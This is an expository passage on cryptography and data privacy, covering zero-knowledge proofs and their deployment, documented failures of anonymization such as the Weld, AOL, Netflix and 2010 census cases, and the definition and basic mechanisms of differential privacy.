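On a computer, encryption replaces the boxes. The prover encrypts each colour with fresh random bits. To open a box, the prover reveals the colour and those bits, and the verifier repeats the encryption to check that it gives the same ciphertext. Each ciphertext must have only one possible decryption, so that the prover can't change a colour after seeing which edge the verifier picked.

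The simulator has no colouring. It picks an edge at random, encrypts two different random colours at its ends, and encrypts a meaningless 0 at every other point. If the verifier's program selects that edge, the simulator reveals the two colours and keeps the round. If not, it rewinds the program and tries again. For a graph with 100 edges, it needs about 100 attempts per round, or 100,000 for the whole proof, which is easy for a computer.

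These simulated conversations differ from real ones because nearly all the boxes contain zeros. A cheating verifier might also choose its edge by looking for patterns in the ciphertexts. Goldreich and colleagues therefore prove by a reduction that any efficient algorithm that could tell simulated conversations from real ones could also tell encryptions of different colours apart. This means the proof is zero-knowledge if the encryption is secure.

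### Why colouring is enough

An NP statement is one that, if true, has short evidence anyone can check quickly. Examples are "this network has a route that visits every point once" and "this ciphertext contains a vote for one of the five candidates". Three-colouring is NP-complete, which means that an efficient procedure turns any NP statement into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. It also turns evidence for the statement into a colouring. To prove an NP statement in zero knowledge, the prover therefore translates it into a graph and runs the protocol with the boxes. This prover needs only the evidence and an ordinary computer, unlike the prover in the general definition.

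This also covers mathematical theorems, because anyone can check a fully formal proof line by line. In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, Blum (1986) told the International Congress of Mathematicians that people could give highly convincing evidence that they know a proof without revealing anything else about it.

Goldreich and colleagues were more interested in designing protocols. A designer can first write a protocol that is secure if everyone follows the instructions, then require each participant to prove in zero-knowledge that every message they send follows those instructions. A participant who deviates can't complete the proof, and the proofs don't reveal anyone's secrets.

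The theorem assumes that secure encryption of this kind exists, which it does if there are one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The secrecy therefore holds only against efficient verifiers. Someone who recorded the conversation and broke the encryption years later could read the colouring. This weakness is probably unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues cite theorems by Fortnow and by Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showing that if an NP-complete problem had a proof whose secrecy held against unlimited computing power, there would be a collapse to a few levels in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever harder classes of problems. Most theorists think that collapse very unlikely. Designers can protect the secrecy fully if they accept soundness that holds only against efficient provers. Cryptographers call such a system an argument instead of a proof, and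 most systems now in use are arguments.

So within a year of the definition, theorists knew that zero-knowledge proofs existed for nearly anything anyone might want to prove. But translating a realistic computation into a graph could easily produce a million edges and half a million points. Cutting a cheating prover's chance of success to 0.004 percent would then take about ten million rounds, in which the prover would send about five trillion encrypted colours.

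### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

A live conversation is also inconvenient, because a prover who wants to convince a thousand people has to talk to each of them. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to remove the conversation. The verifier in these protocols only sends random questions, so the prover can compute them itself by putting its own first messages through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that looks random.

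To prove that 23 is a residue in this way, the prover picks 128 values of u, hashes them together with the statement, and uses 128 bits of the result as the questions. It then publishes the values and the answers in one message. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the answers. A cheat can't choose the values to suit the questions, because changing any value produces a new set of questions.

In a conversation with twenty rounds, a cheat has a one in a million chance of success, and the verifier notices a failure. If the challenges come from a hash function instead, the cheat can privately try a million sets of values on a laptop and publish only the one that works. Designers of non-interactive proofs therefore usually aim for 128 bits of security, meaning that a forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

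The step gave up several guarantees of the 1985 definition. Soundness no longer holds against provers with unlimited computing power, who could keep trying until a false proof passed. Even against efficient provers, the general proof of soundness treats the hash function as a random oracle, and researchers have since found cases where a real hash function breaks the guarantee. The published proof also convinces everyone who sees it, whereas a recorded conversation convinces nobody. This is useful for signatures and public ledgers, but a drawback for someone who wants to convince one person in confidence.

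The simulator also had to change, because a single message leaves no conversation to rewind. If a simulator with no special power could produce acceptable proofs without the secret, it would have to work on false statements too, since otherwise running it would be a quick way to tell true statements from false ones. A cheating prover could then use it to prove false statements. The simulator for a Fiat–Shamir proof can therefore choose the hash function's outputs. Nobody can do that with a real hash function, so it is no longer literally true that the verifier could have produced the same message alone.

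### Short proofs and a secret to destroy

Fiat and Shamir's method made proofs convenient to send, but they were still longer than the evidence they hid. In a separate line of work that addressed length, theorists discovered that a prover can write a proof so that a verifier can check it by reading a few randomly chosen places. According to Communications of the ACM, if the statement is false, errors are likely to show up wherever the verifier looks. In 1992 Joe Kilian used this discovery to design arguments much shorter than the computation they were about, and in 1994 Micali used a hash function to compress them into a single message. The SNARK, or "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", developed from this work.

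They went unused in practice for almost twenty years because producing one took far too much computation. Practical systems use polynomials to make errors easy to detect. The prover turns each step of a computation into an equation between numbers modulo a large prime, then combines the equations into two polynomials that are identical exactly when every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. For a computation with a million steps, d is roughly a million, while the prime is about 2²⁵⁴. If even one step is wrong, the polynomials differ at nearly every point, and a check at one random point misses the error with probability about 2⁻²³⁴.

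The prover must not know the point before it fixes the polynomials. In one family of SNARKs, someone picks a secret point s in advance and publishes encoded versions of s, s², s³ and so on. The prover can use these to compute the encoded value of a polynomial at s without learning s. In 2013 researchers at Microsoft and IBM built Pinocchio, a system of this kind whose proofs were 288 bytes regardless of the length of the computation.

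But anyone who knows s can choose false polynomials that agree at that one point, and so prove anything. Someone therefore has to create s and then destroy it, a step cryptographers call a trusted set-up. The simulator for these proofs can produce convincing proofs without the prover's secret because it is allowed to know s, and anyone who kept a copy of s could do the same.

The first large-scale use was the digital currency Zcash, which launched in October 2016, thirty-one years after the definition. Bitcoin publishes every payment, but a Zcash user can encrypt the sender, recipient and amount and attach a SNARK proving that the money exists, that the user hasn't already spent it and that the amounts balance. Six people carried out the original set-up, each creating one share of the secret. Anyone with all six shares could have created money unnoticed, because the amounts are hidden, but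 could not have read other people's payments. One participant destroying their share was enough to prevent such forgery, but a mistake in what the group published turned out to leave another way to forge money. About ninety people took part in a second set-up for an upgrade in 2018, and in 2022 Zcash added a proof system that needs no trusted set-up.

### Checking a blockchain without recomputing it

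On most blockchains, thousands of computers each repeat every transaction to check it, which limits how many transactions the network can handle. In a rollup, one operator processes a large batch of transactions elsewhere and posts the result to the main chain with a short proof that it is correct. Rollups of this kind have run on the Ethereum blockchain since about 2020. People call them "ZK rollups", but many use proofs that are short and sound without being zero-knowledge, because the transactions are public.

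Ethereum's developers now want to do the same for the main chain, which adds a block of transactions every twelve seconds. In May 2025 the company Succinct proved 93 percent of a sample of 10,000 blocks in less than that time, using 200 graphics cards, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM 'SP1 Hypercube,' claims real-time Ethereum proving*. A later version reached 99.7 percent with 16 newer cards, according to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*. Across all competing systems, the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds during 2025, and the cost fell by a factor of 45, according to Kadianakis (2025) in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*. By December the tracking site Ethproofs (2025) had verified proofs of about 200,000 blocks.

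The proofs do not yet replace the old method of repeating every transaction. In October 2026 a trial on one of Ethereum's test networks was producing proofs in six to seven seconds, but EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* notes that the computers validating the chain still had to run the software that does this. Ethereum's current block timetable leaves only one or two seconds to make a proof. A planned upgrade would extend this to between six and nine seconds, according to *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026*, so the trial's proofs would only just fit.

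Part of the speed came from weaker guarantees. Many of these systems are STARKs, which rely on hash functions and need no trusted set-up. Their proofs run to hundreds of kilobytes, compared with hundreds of bytes for the SNARKs in Zcash. To keep the proofs from growing larger, designers set the security level using unproved mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers disproved in 2025. Kadianakis, of the Ethereum Foundation, warned that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, so forging a proof would take about a millionth of the computation. A forger could create money from nothing or steal other people's. The foundation responded by asking for security that designers can prove without such conjectures, with a target of 100 bits by May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year.

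### Proving one's age with a phone

David Chaum proposed anonymous credentials in 1985, the same year Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff presented zero-knowledge proofs. An issuer, such as a government, gives a user a signed credential, and the user can later convince a website that they have one without revealing which. *Anonymous credentials* (2026) explains that which credential it is must stay hidden even if the website and the issuer work together to identify the user.

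Most schemes for doing this needed new kinds of signature. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, describe why they were hard to deploy. Governments have bought signing equipment that supports only older standards, mainly RSA and ECDSA, and the security chips in phones have the same limitation. A general-purpose SNARK can prove facts about an ordinary signature, but systems from 2015 and 2016 took about one to three minutes per proof. They also needed a trusted set-up, which every issuer and website would have to trust. Frigo and shelat thought organizing one would be impractical among, for example, all the US states that issue driving licences.

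Much of the delay came from the arithmetic of ECDSA signatures, which use numbers modulo a prime that is badly suited to fast proof systems. Earlier designs imitated this arithmetic modulo a more convenient prime, which multiplied the number of operations by 40 to 100. Frigo and shelat, who work at Google, found a way to keep the original prime, with the most demanding step taking about four times the usual computation. Their system, Longfellow, proves a fact about a standard digital identity document in 1.2 seconds on a phone. It needs no trusted set-up and relies only on a hash function, which the security proof treats as a random oracle.

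Longfellow's designers gave up very short proofs to achieve this. Its proofs are about 300 kilobytes, and checking one takes 0.68 seconds on a Pixel 6 Pro phone, according to eid-privacy's *Longfellow*. A blockchain needs short proofs because thousands of computers have to store and check them. Its prover can also use a rack of graphics cards. With a wallet, the prover is a phone and the verifier is a company with servers, so it makes sense to save the phone's time rather than shorten the proof.

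The proof also depends on hardware. If a credential is anonymous, a user can copy it for a friend and nobody can tell which credential to cancel. Frigo and shelat call this the most critical obstacle. Issuers therefore tie each credential to the security chip in one phone, and the chip must take part every time the user presents the credential. The website learns only that an issuer signed a document with a birth date more than eighteen years ago, and that the phone the document belongs to is present. The proof's mathematical soundness doesn't cover someone who extracts the chip's key or borrows an adult's phone.

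Deployment followed quickly. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge age checks to its phone wallet, with the dating service Bumble as an early partner. Sparkasse, a network of 343 German savings banks with more than 50 million customers, announced an age-checking service that uses the technology (Stapelberg, 2025, *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*). In September 2026 Google gave the Longfellow code to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe. In *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation* (Shelat, 2026), shelat says he hopes the code will become a "quantum-safe standard" for digital identity. The proofs may well be quantum-safe, but the ECDSA signatures they are about are not, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge an issuer's signature and then produce a valid proof that the forged document was correctly signed.

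The European Union has its own age-checking app. The first version, released to developers in July 2025, had no zero-knowledge proofs. It used each proof of age only once, so that websites couldn't track a user by comparing records. An issuer that kept copies of the proofs could still have matched them with a website's records. Zero-knowledge proofs were added to the design in October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Blueprint for an age verification solution to help protect minors online*. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* (2026) reported that when the Commission declared the app ready in April 2026, zero-knowledge proofs were available on Android but not yet on iPhones, which were to use batches of single-use tokens in the meantime. The Commission asked member states to offer the app to the public by the end of 2026.

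Some privacy advocates think the technology is a distraction. About half of US states now have some law requiring websites to check ages. Barnett (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that zero-knowledge proofs don't solve the problems with such laws. The definition supports part of this objection, because it limits only what a website learns from the proof. The website may still recognize a visitor by an internet address or an account. A user of the EU app may also have to scan a passport and record a video selfie to get a proof of age, though the app compares the two on the phone without sending them to a server. The definition also doesn't limit how often people have to prove their age. Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, reports that a law proposed in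 the EU in September 2026 would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services, with digital identity wallets as the long-term method.

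## Why did removing names and blurring records fail to protect people?

Unlike someone sending a secret message, a hospital or census office that publishes data wants strangers to learn about a population without learning about any one person in it. For decades, publishers relied on ad hoc anonymization, removing names or blurring records without defining what an attacker must be unable to learn. As with the old ciphers, the main evidence that this worked was that no one had shown that it failed.

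### The governor's hospital records

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held medical records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. Believing the data were anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The records had no names, but they included each patient's sex, birth date and five-digit ZIP code.

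Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid twenty dollars for the list of registered voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The list gave each voter's name and address, along with the birth date, sex and ZIP code that also appeared in the insurance records. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. According to *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002), six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code. An insurance record with those three values was therefore apparently his, as were the diagnoses and prescriptions in it.

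Most Americans seemed to be just as exposed. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex were probably enough to single out 216 million of 248 million people, or 87 percent. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) found lower figures of 61 percent for 1990 and 63 percent for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the gap, but suspected that the 1990 data gave ages within each ZIP code too coarsely. He also found that replacing the full birth date with the birth year cut the share from 63 percent to 0.2 percent, which made blurring look promising.

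Barth-Jones (2012) argues in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the voter list alone could not have proved which medical record was Weld's. The list covered only about 55 percent of Cambridge's residents, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. Barth-Jones estimates a 62 percent chance that no other man did. But Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers had reported his hospital, his tests, his flu diagnosis and his discharge the next day. Anyone could have recognized his record from those details. Barth-Jones reasonably concludes that Weld was an unusually easy target, but this also means that removing birth dates would not have protected him.

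### Hiding each record in a group

Sweeney's remedy, first developed with Pierangela Samarati, was to blur records until each looked like several others. The publisher lists the facts that outsiders might find elsewhere, such as birth date, sex and ZIP code, which together form the quasi-identifier. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears at least k times. Someone who links a 4-anonymous table to a voter list can narrow a person down to four records at best.

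Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, showed with an invented hospital why this isn't enough. Its table of twelve patients is 4-anonymous:

| ZIP code | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 130xx | under 30 | heart disease, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 1485x | 40 or over | cancer, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 130xx | 30 to 39 | cancer, cancer, cancer, cancer |

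Alice sees an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob, who is 31 and lives in ZIP code 13053. She can't tell which of the last four records is his, but all four patients have cancer, so she learns that Bob does too. This is called a homogeneity attack. Alice can also use a background knowledge attack on her pen-friend Umeko, a 21-year-old Japanese woman in ZIP code 13068 who she knows is a patient at the same hospital. Umeko has either heart disease or a viral infection. Heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, so Alice concludes that Umeko almost certainly has the infection.

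Groups like Bob's would be common enough to matter. Suppose a table divides 60,000 people into groups of five, and each person has one of three equally common conditions. All five people in a group have the same condition with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore reveal the condition of all their members, 740 people in total.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity, which requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive fact. One way to make this precise uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If a fraction p(s) of a group has condition s, the group must satisfy

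−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ,

where the sum runs over all the conditions. A group with ℓ equally common conditions just meets this requirement. To be sure of someone's condition, an attacker now has to rule out at least ℓ − 1 others. The publisher doesn't have to predict what the attacker knows, only how many such facts. Machanavajjhala and colleagues acknowledged that no publisher can reveal anything about the data and still be safe against unlimited background knowledge.

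The next attack needed no special knowledge of the victim's health. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) describes a hypothetical table of 10,000 people tested for a virus, of whom 1 percent are positive. A group with 25 positive and 25 negative results is as diverse as possible with only two outcomes, but anyone known to be in it now appears to have a 50 percent chance of being positive, up from 1 percent. A group with 49 positives and 1 negative is exactly as diverse as one with 1 positive and 49 negatives, though being in the first is far more damaging. Diversity also doesn't measure how similar the values are in meaning. If the three conditions in a group are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, an attacker learns that everyone in it has a stomach disease.

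Li and colleagues therefore proposed t-closeness, which requires the distribution of the sensitive fact within each group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. The distance depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the table contains nine salaries, from 3,000 to 11,000 in steps of 1,000, and moving all the probability from the lowest to the highest counts as a distance of 1. A group with salaries of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 is 0.375 away from the whole table. A group with 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 is only 0.167 away, because its salaries are more spread out. A limit of t = 0.2 would allow the second group and forbid the first.

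This protection makes the data less useful to researchers. A medical researcher may want to know whether a disease is more common at certain ages or in certain places, and a small t hides these differences. Li and colleagues accept this because an attacker would use the same differences to make inferences about individuals.

All three definitions also require the publisher to sort the columns of a table into facts outsiders might know and facts they don't. This is at least plausible for a hospital table with a few columns, but it made little sense for the data that internet companies were starting to collect.

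### Searches and films

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches made by some 657,000 customers over three months. It replaced each customer's name with a number. Customer 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, used these clues to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also searched for "hand tremors" and "bipolar", but she told the reporters that she often looked up illnesses for her friends. A stranger who identified her could have drawn false conclusions about her health as well as true ones.

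AOL apologized and withdrew the file, but copies kept circulating. The company knew of no other customer who had been identified, though several bloggers claimed to have identified some. One confirmed case does not show how many other customers were at risk.

An attack on film ratings gave a better measure. In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. To help contestants, it published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but without names. Netflix told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, because it had published only a sample and altered some of the ratings data.

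Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an attacker would need to know. They took records from the file, gave a matching program a few ratings from each, and checked whether it could find the right subscriber. The program scored every record by how well it fitted this information, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It reported a match only if the best score was clearly higher than the second best. The program could identify 99 percent of subscribers from eight ratings, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. It could identify 68 percent from two ratings with dates accurate to three days. Without dates, it could identify 84 percent from eight ratings, six of them correct, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated.

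These tests took the clues from the Netflix data itself. To see whether outside information would work, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix records with ratings that a few dozen people had posted on the film website IMDb. They found two apparent matches. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up for one person and 15 for the other, while the gap for nearly everyone else was at most 2. Nobody could check the two matches against Netflix's customer list, and the sample was too small to show how many people were exposed. But a colleague might easily learn eight of a subscriber's ratings by chatting about films at work, and could then look up everything else that subscriber had rated.

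k-anonymity cannot repair a file like this. Any film could be the one that an attacker happens to know about, so every column belongs in the quasi-identifier. Each record would then have to match several others on thousands of films, but most subscribers' ratings resemble nobody else's even roughly. Blurring the data enough to create such groups would destroy the patterns that the contestants needed. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, point out that 33 bits of information are enough to distinguish everyone on Earth. A list of hundreds of films or places contains far more than that, even if no single entry identifies anyone.

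### Exact answers from coarse totals

Publishing only totals instead of individual records can also fail to protect people, even though each total combines several people or firms. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork et al., 2026), written to oppose a US government ban on protecting statistics with random noise, shows how this can happen.

A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each has one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The statistics office never publishes a figure for a single firm, so it combines them in pairs. Suppose it publishes these numbers of employees:

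- both firms in North Bend: 17
- both firms in South Bend: 29
- both breweries: 32
- both bottlers: 14
- both publicly owned firms: 21

Adding the brewery total to the total for publicly owned firms gives 53. This counts the North Bend brewery twice and each of the South Bend firms once. Subtracting the 29 people who work in South Bend leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. The other totals then show that the North Bend bottler has 5, the South Bend brewery 20 and the South Bend bottler 9.

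The first four totals don't reveal any of this. If the North Bend brewery had 13 employees instead of 12, the others could have 4, 19 and 10, and all four totals would stay the same. Once the fifth total is published, only one set of counts fits all five. An official who checked each total separately would find that it covered two firms and approve it. Recovering individual values by combining published statistics is called a reconstruction attack.

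### How wrong the answers have to be

The brewery attack relies on exact totals, so an obvious defence is to add small errors to them. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large those errors would have to be. In their model, each of n people has a secret bit, say 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The attacker can name any group and learn how many people in it are ill, with an error of at most E.

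Suppose E is 1, and Ann, Bob and Carol are all healthy. The true count for these three is 0, so the published count is at most 1. If all three were ill, the published count would be at least 2. The attacker can therefore rule out that all three are ill, despite the errors.

The same reasoning works for a whole database. The attacker looks for any list of ill and healthy people that fits every published count to within E. The list can't wrongly mark more than 2E healthy people as ill, because then it wouldn't fit the published count for exactly those people. The same limit applies to ill people marked as healthy, so the list contains at most 4E mistakes. With 100 people and counts that are off by up to 2, any list that fits must be right about at least 92 of them.

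An attacker with unlimited time can therefore recover nearly everyone's data unless the errors are a substantial fraction of n. This attack is impractical because it needs a count for every possible group, and 100 people form 2¹⁰⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim's second result covers realistic attackers. If the errors grow more slowly than the square root of n, an efficient algorithm can recover all but a small fraction of the bits from about n(log n)² counts of randomly chosen groups. The algorithm uses linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of linear constraints.

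For a million people, the square root is a thousand, so rounding every count to the nearest ten would offer little protection against someone who could get enough of the counts. Errors of about a thousand might be tolerable, because if the million people were a random sample of a larger population, sampling alone would give a count a standard deviation of up to 500. The theorem applies to any method of answering whose errors stay below the threshold. Dinur and Nissim also showed that smaller errors can protect people if the publisher limits the number of questions, and this work led to differential privacy.

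### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau publishes detailed tables for city blocks, some of which have only a few residents. The law requires it to keep individual responses confidential. According to Desfontaines in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping from 1990 to 2010, exchanging details between randomly chosen records before compiling the tables.

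The Bureau later attacked its own 2010 census. Its researchers treated the published tables as a system of equations and searched for individual records that would produce them. In 2019 it reported that 46 percent of the reconstructed records exactly matched a real person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Allowing an error of one year in age raised this to 71 percent. The researchers then linked the records to commercial databases containing names and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population.

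Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who work on population data at the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau had no control group. A block with many residents is likely to contain a 35-year-old woman, for example, so even random guesses will often match someone. They invented people with random ages and sexes and found that 52.6 percent matched a real person on the same block. When they also gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block, 40.9 percent matched on age, sex, race and ethnicity. The Bureau's rate was not much higher, at 46 percent, and they concluded that its experiment had not demonstrated a credible threat.

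The objection shows that an overall match rate is a poor measure of privacy. In a 2025 reply, John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, and his colleagues applied a more demanding test. They used 34 published tables and the age ranges from block statistics, and found that only one set of records fitted the tables in 70 percent of blocks, which contained 97 million people. An attacker could identify these blocks from the published tables alone and so, unlike someone guessing at random, would know that the reconstruction there was right.

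They then looked in these blocks for people who were easy to single out and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one on their block. An attacker who already knew their addresses, ages and sexes could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95 percent accuracy. Ruggles and Van Riper's method of guessing would be wrong about all of them, because it always picks the most common answer. The reply therefore seems to meet the two critics' main objection, but only for about 1 percent of the population, far fewer than the 52 million people in the original announcement.

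According to Desfontaines, demographers have admitted that this attack, reconstructing records from census tables, was common practice.

### Faster attackers

Two reporters identified Thelma Arnold by reading her searches and following up the clues. Language models can now do similar work on many people at once. In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported that their system could link up to 68 percent of the online accounts in a test to the right person or to another account by the same person, with 90 percent of its proposed links correct. The best earlier method linked almost none at that accuracy. One test matched people across film discussions on Reddit, much as Narayanan and Shmatikov had matched Netflix subscribers to IMDb, but it used ordinary conversation instead of ratings and dates.

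Interviews can also identify people after their names are removed. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with names removed. Tianshi Li, a privacy researcher, examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and found that a widely available language model with web search could link six of them to specific publications. In some cases this identified the person interviewed. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but Li needed no special data or equipment.

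### Guessing what the attacker knows

Each of these schemes depended on an assumption about what the attacker already knew. Sweeney explicitly stated that k-anonymity assumes the publisher can identify every attribute that might also appear in outside data, though she conceded that a publisher "cannot always know what each recipient of the data knows". ℓ-diversity assumes the attacker knows only a limited number of damaging facts about the victim. t-closeness lets the attacker know how common each sensitive value is in the whole table, but still relies on the publisher to list the quasi-identifier correctly. AOL and Netflix assumed nobody could recognize a person from their searches or film ratings, and the Census Bureau assumed nobody could turn its tables back into records.

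Semantic security holds no matter what the adversary already knows about the message. A data publisher needs this guarantee even more than someone sending a message does, because a published file can't be recalled and outsiders may combine it with databases that don't exist yet. Narayanan and Shmatikov argued in 2019 that protection should rest on provable guarantees instead of the absence of known attacks. They wanted anyone who releases supposedly anonymous data to have to show that nobody can link it to individuals, instead of leaving privacy advocates to show that somebody can.

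## How did differential privacy define privacy for statistics, and how has it fared in use?

In 1977, five years before semantic security was defined, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius set a goal for published statistics. Cryptographers later restated it as the requirement that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without that access. Semantic security is much the same requirement applied to a ciphertext, and encryption schemes meet it. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, then at Microsoft, proved that no useful release of statistics can meet Dalenius's goal.

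Her example was the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose an attacker knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a statistics office publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, the attacker learns Gross's height, even if the office never collected any data about her.

Dwork and Moni Naor's general proof constructs a clue like this for any useful release. A release is useful only if readers could not have predicted all of it. Someone who knew the statistics in advance, along with a secret about Ann, could convert the unpredictable part into nearly random bits and use them as a one-time pad to encrypt the secret. An attacker who holds the ciphertext learns nothing from it until the statistics appear, and can then decrypt it. Real attackers are unlikely to have such a ciphertext, but Dalenius's goal covers everything an attacker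 might know beforehand, including this.

Encryption avoids the problem because only the intended reader has a key, whereas published statistics inform researchers and attackers alike.

### With and without one person's data

The attacker would have learned Gross's height whether or not she was in the database. Dwork therefore asked how much difference a person's own data could make, instead of trying to prevent every inference about that person. She turned this question into a definition in 2006 with Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith.

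The definition applies to a mechanism, the procedure that turns a database into published output. A mechanism M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come from M's own random choices, such as the noise it adds. With ε = 0.1, Ann's data can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so her data can't make any result much less likely either.

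This limits how far the output can shift an attacker's odds. Suppose he knows everyone else's data and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Ann has some disease. If e^ε is 3, the published statistics can at most triple the odds, which raises his estimate to just under 3 percent. If he started at 50 percent, his estimate can rise to at most 75 percent.

This is a form of indistinguishability, and the 2006 paper used that word for it. Unlike Goldwasser and Micali's definition, it needs no hardness assumption, because it holds against adversaries with unlimited computing power. It also allows the adversary a noticeable advantage, while their definition allows only a negligible one.

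Useful statistics require that allowance. Any database of a million people can be turned into any other of the same size by changing one person's data at a time, in at most a million steps. If ε were a billionth, all million steps would change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.001, a change of about 0.1 percent. The published figures would then barely depend on the data, and people could learn almost nothing from them. Someone therefore has to choose an ε large enough for the figures to be useful.

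Dwork and other colleagues soon introduced a relaxed version, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The relaxed definition permits other kinds of noise that can give more accurate results when an office publishes many statistics. But δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. For example, a mechanism could pick one person at random from a million and publish their entire record. It would satisfy the relaxed definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to one millionth, yet it would expose somebody every time.

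Under either version, statistics can still hurt people. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise the premiums of a smoker who took no part in it. Differential privacy permits this because the study would have reached the same conclusion without any particular smoker. The guarantee also weakens for groups. If ε is 0.1 for each person, it is 0.5 for a family of five, so a fact that the whole family shares is less well protected.

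### Answering with a coin

One method that meets the definition predates it by four decades. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, a way to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. In a common version, each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, while someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, as is the ratio for "no" answers, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. An adversary who sees one person's answer has an advantage of ¾ − ¼ = ½ in telling whether that person's true answer is "yes" or "no". An advantage that large would be disastrous for a cipher, but here anyone who said "yes" can plausibly claim that the answer came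 from the coin.

The researcher can still estimate the total. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 people have used an illegal drug. On average, 900 of them and 2,200 of the other 8,800 say "yes", for a total of 3,100. The researcher subtracts the 2,500 "yes" answers that the second coin produces on average, then doubles the remaining 600 to get 1,200. The coin flips give this estimate a standard deviation of about 87 people.

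### Adding noise to a count

If people trust the statistics office with their true answers, it can publish a much more accurate total. It counts the "yes" answers and adds random noise to the count. Ann's data can change that count by at most 1, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a difference of 1.

Dwork and her colleagues used the Laplace distribution, in which the probability density falls exponentially with distance from zero. For a count, its scale should be 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, and noise x has probability density ¼e^(−|x|/2). Suppose the office publishes 105. If the true count is 100, the noise was 5, with density ¼e^(−2.5). If Ann's data raises the count to 101, the noise was 4, with density ¼e^(−2). The second density is e^0.5 times the first, or about 1.65 times, which is the most the definition allows. The same limit holds for every other published number,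 because changing the count by 1 changes its distance from the published number by at most 1.

This noise has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8, and the error is at most 6 in 95 percent of cases. An error of 6 hardly matters in a count for a town of 50,000 people, but it can make the count for a street of ten people useless. If one person can change a statistic by more than 1, the noise must grow in proportion. For example, when each person contributes up to 1,000 dollars to a total, the noise needs a scale of 2,000 dollars at the same epsilon.

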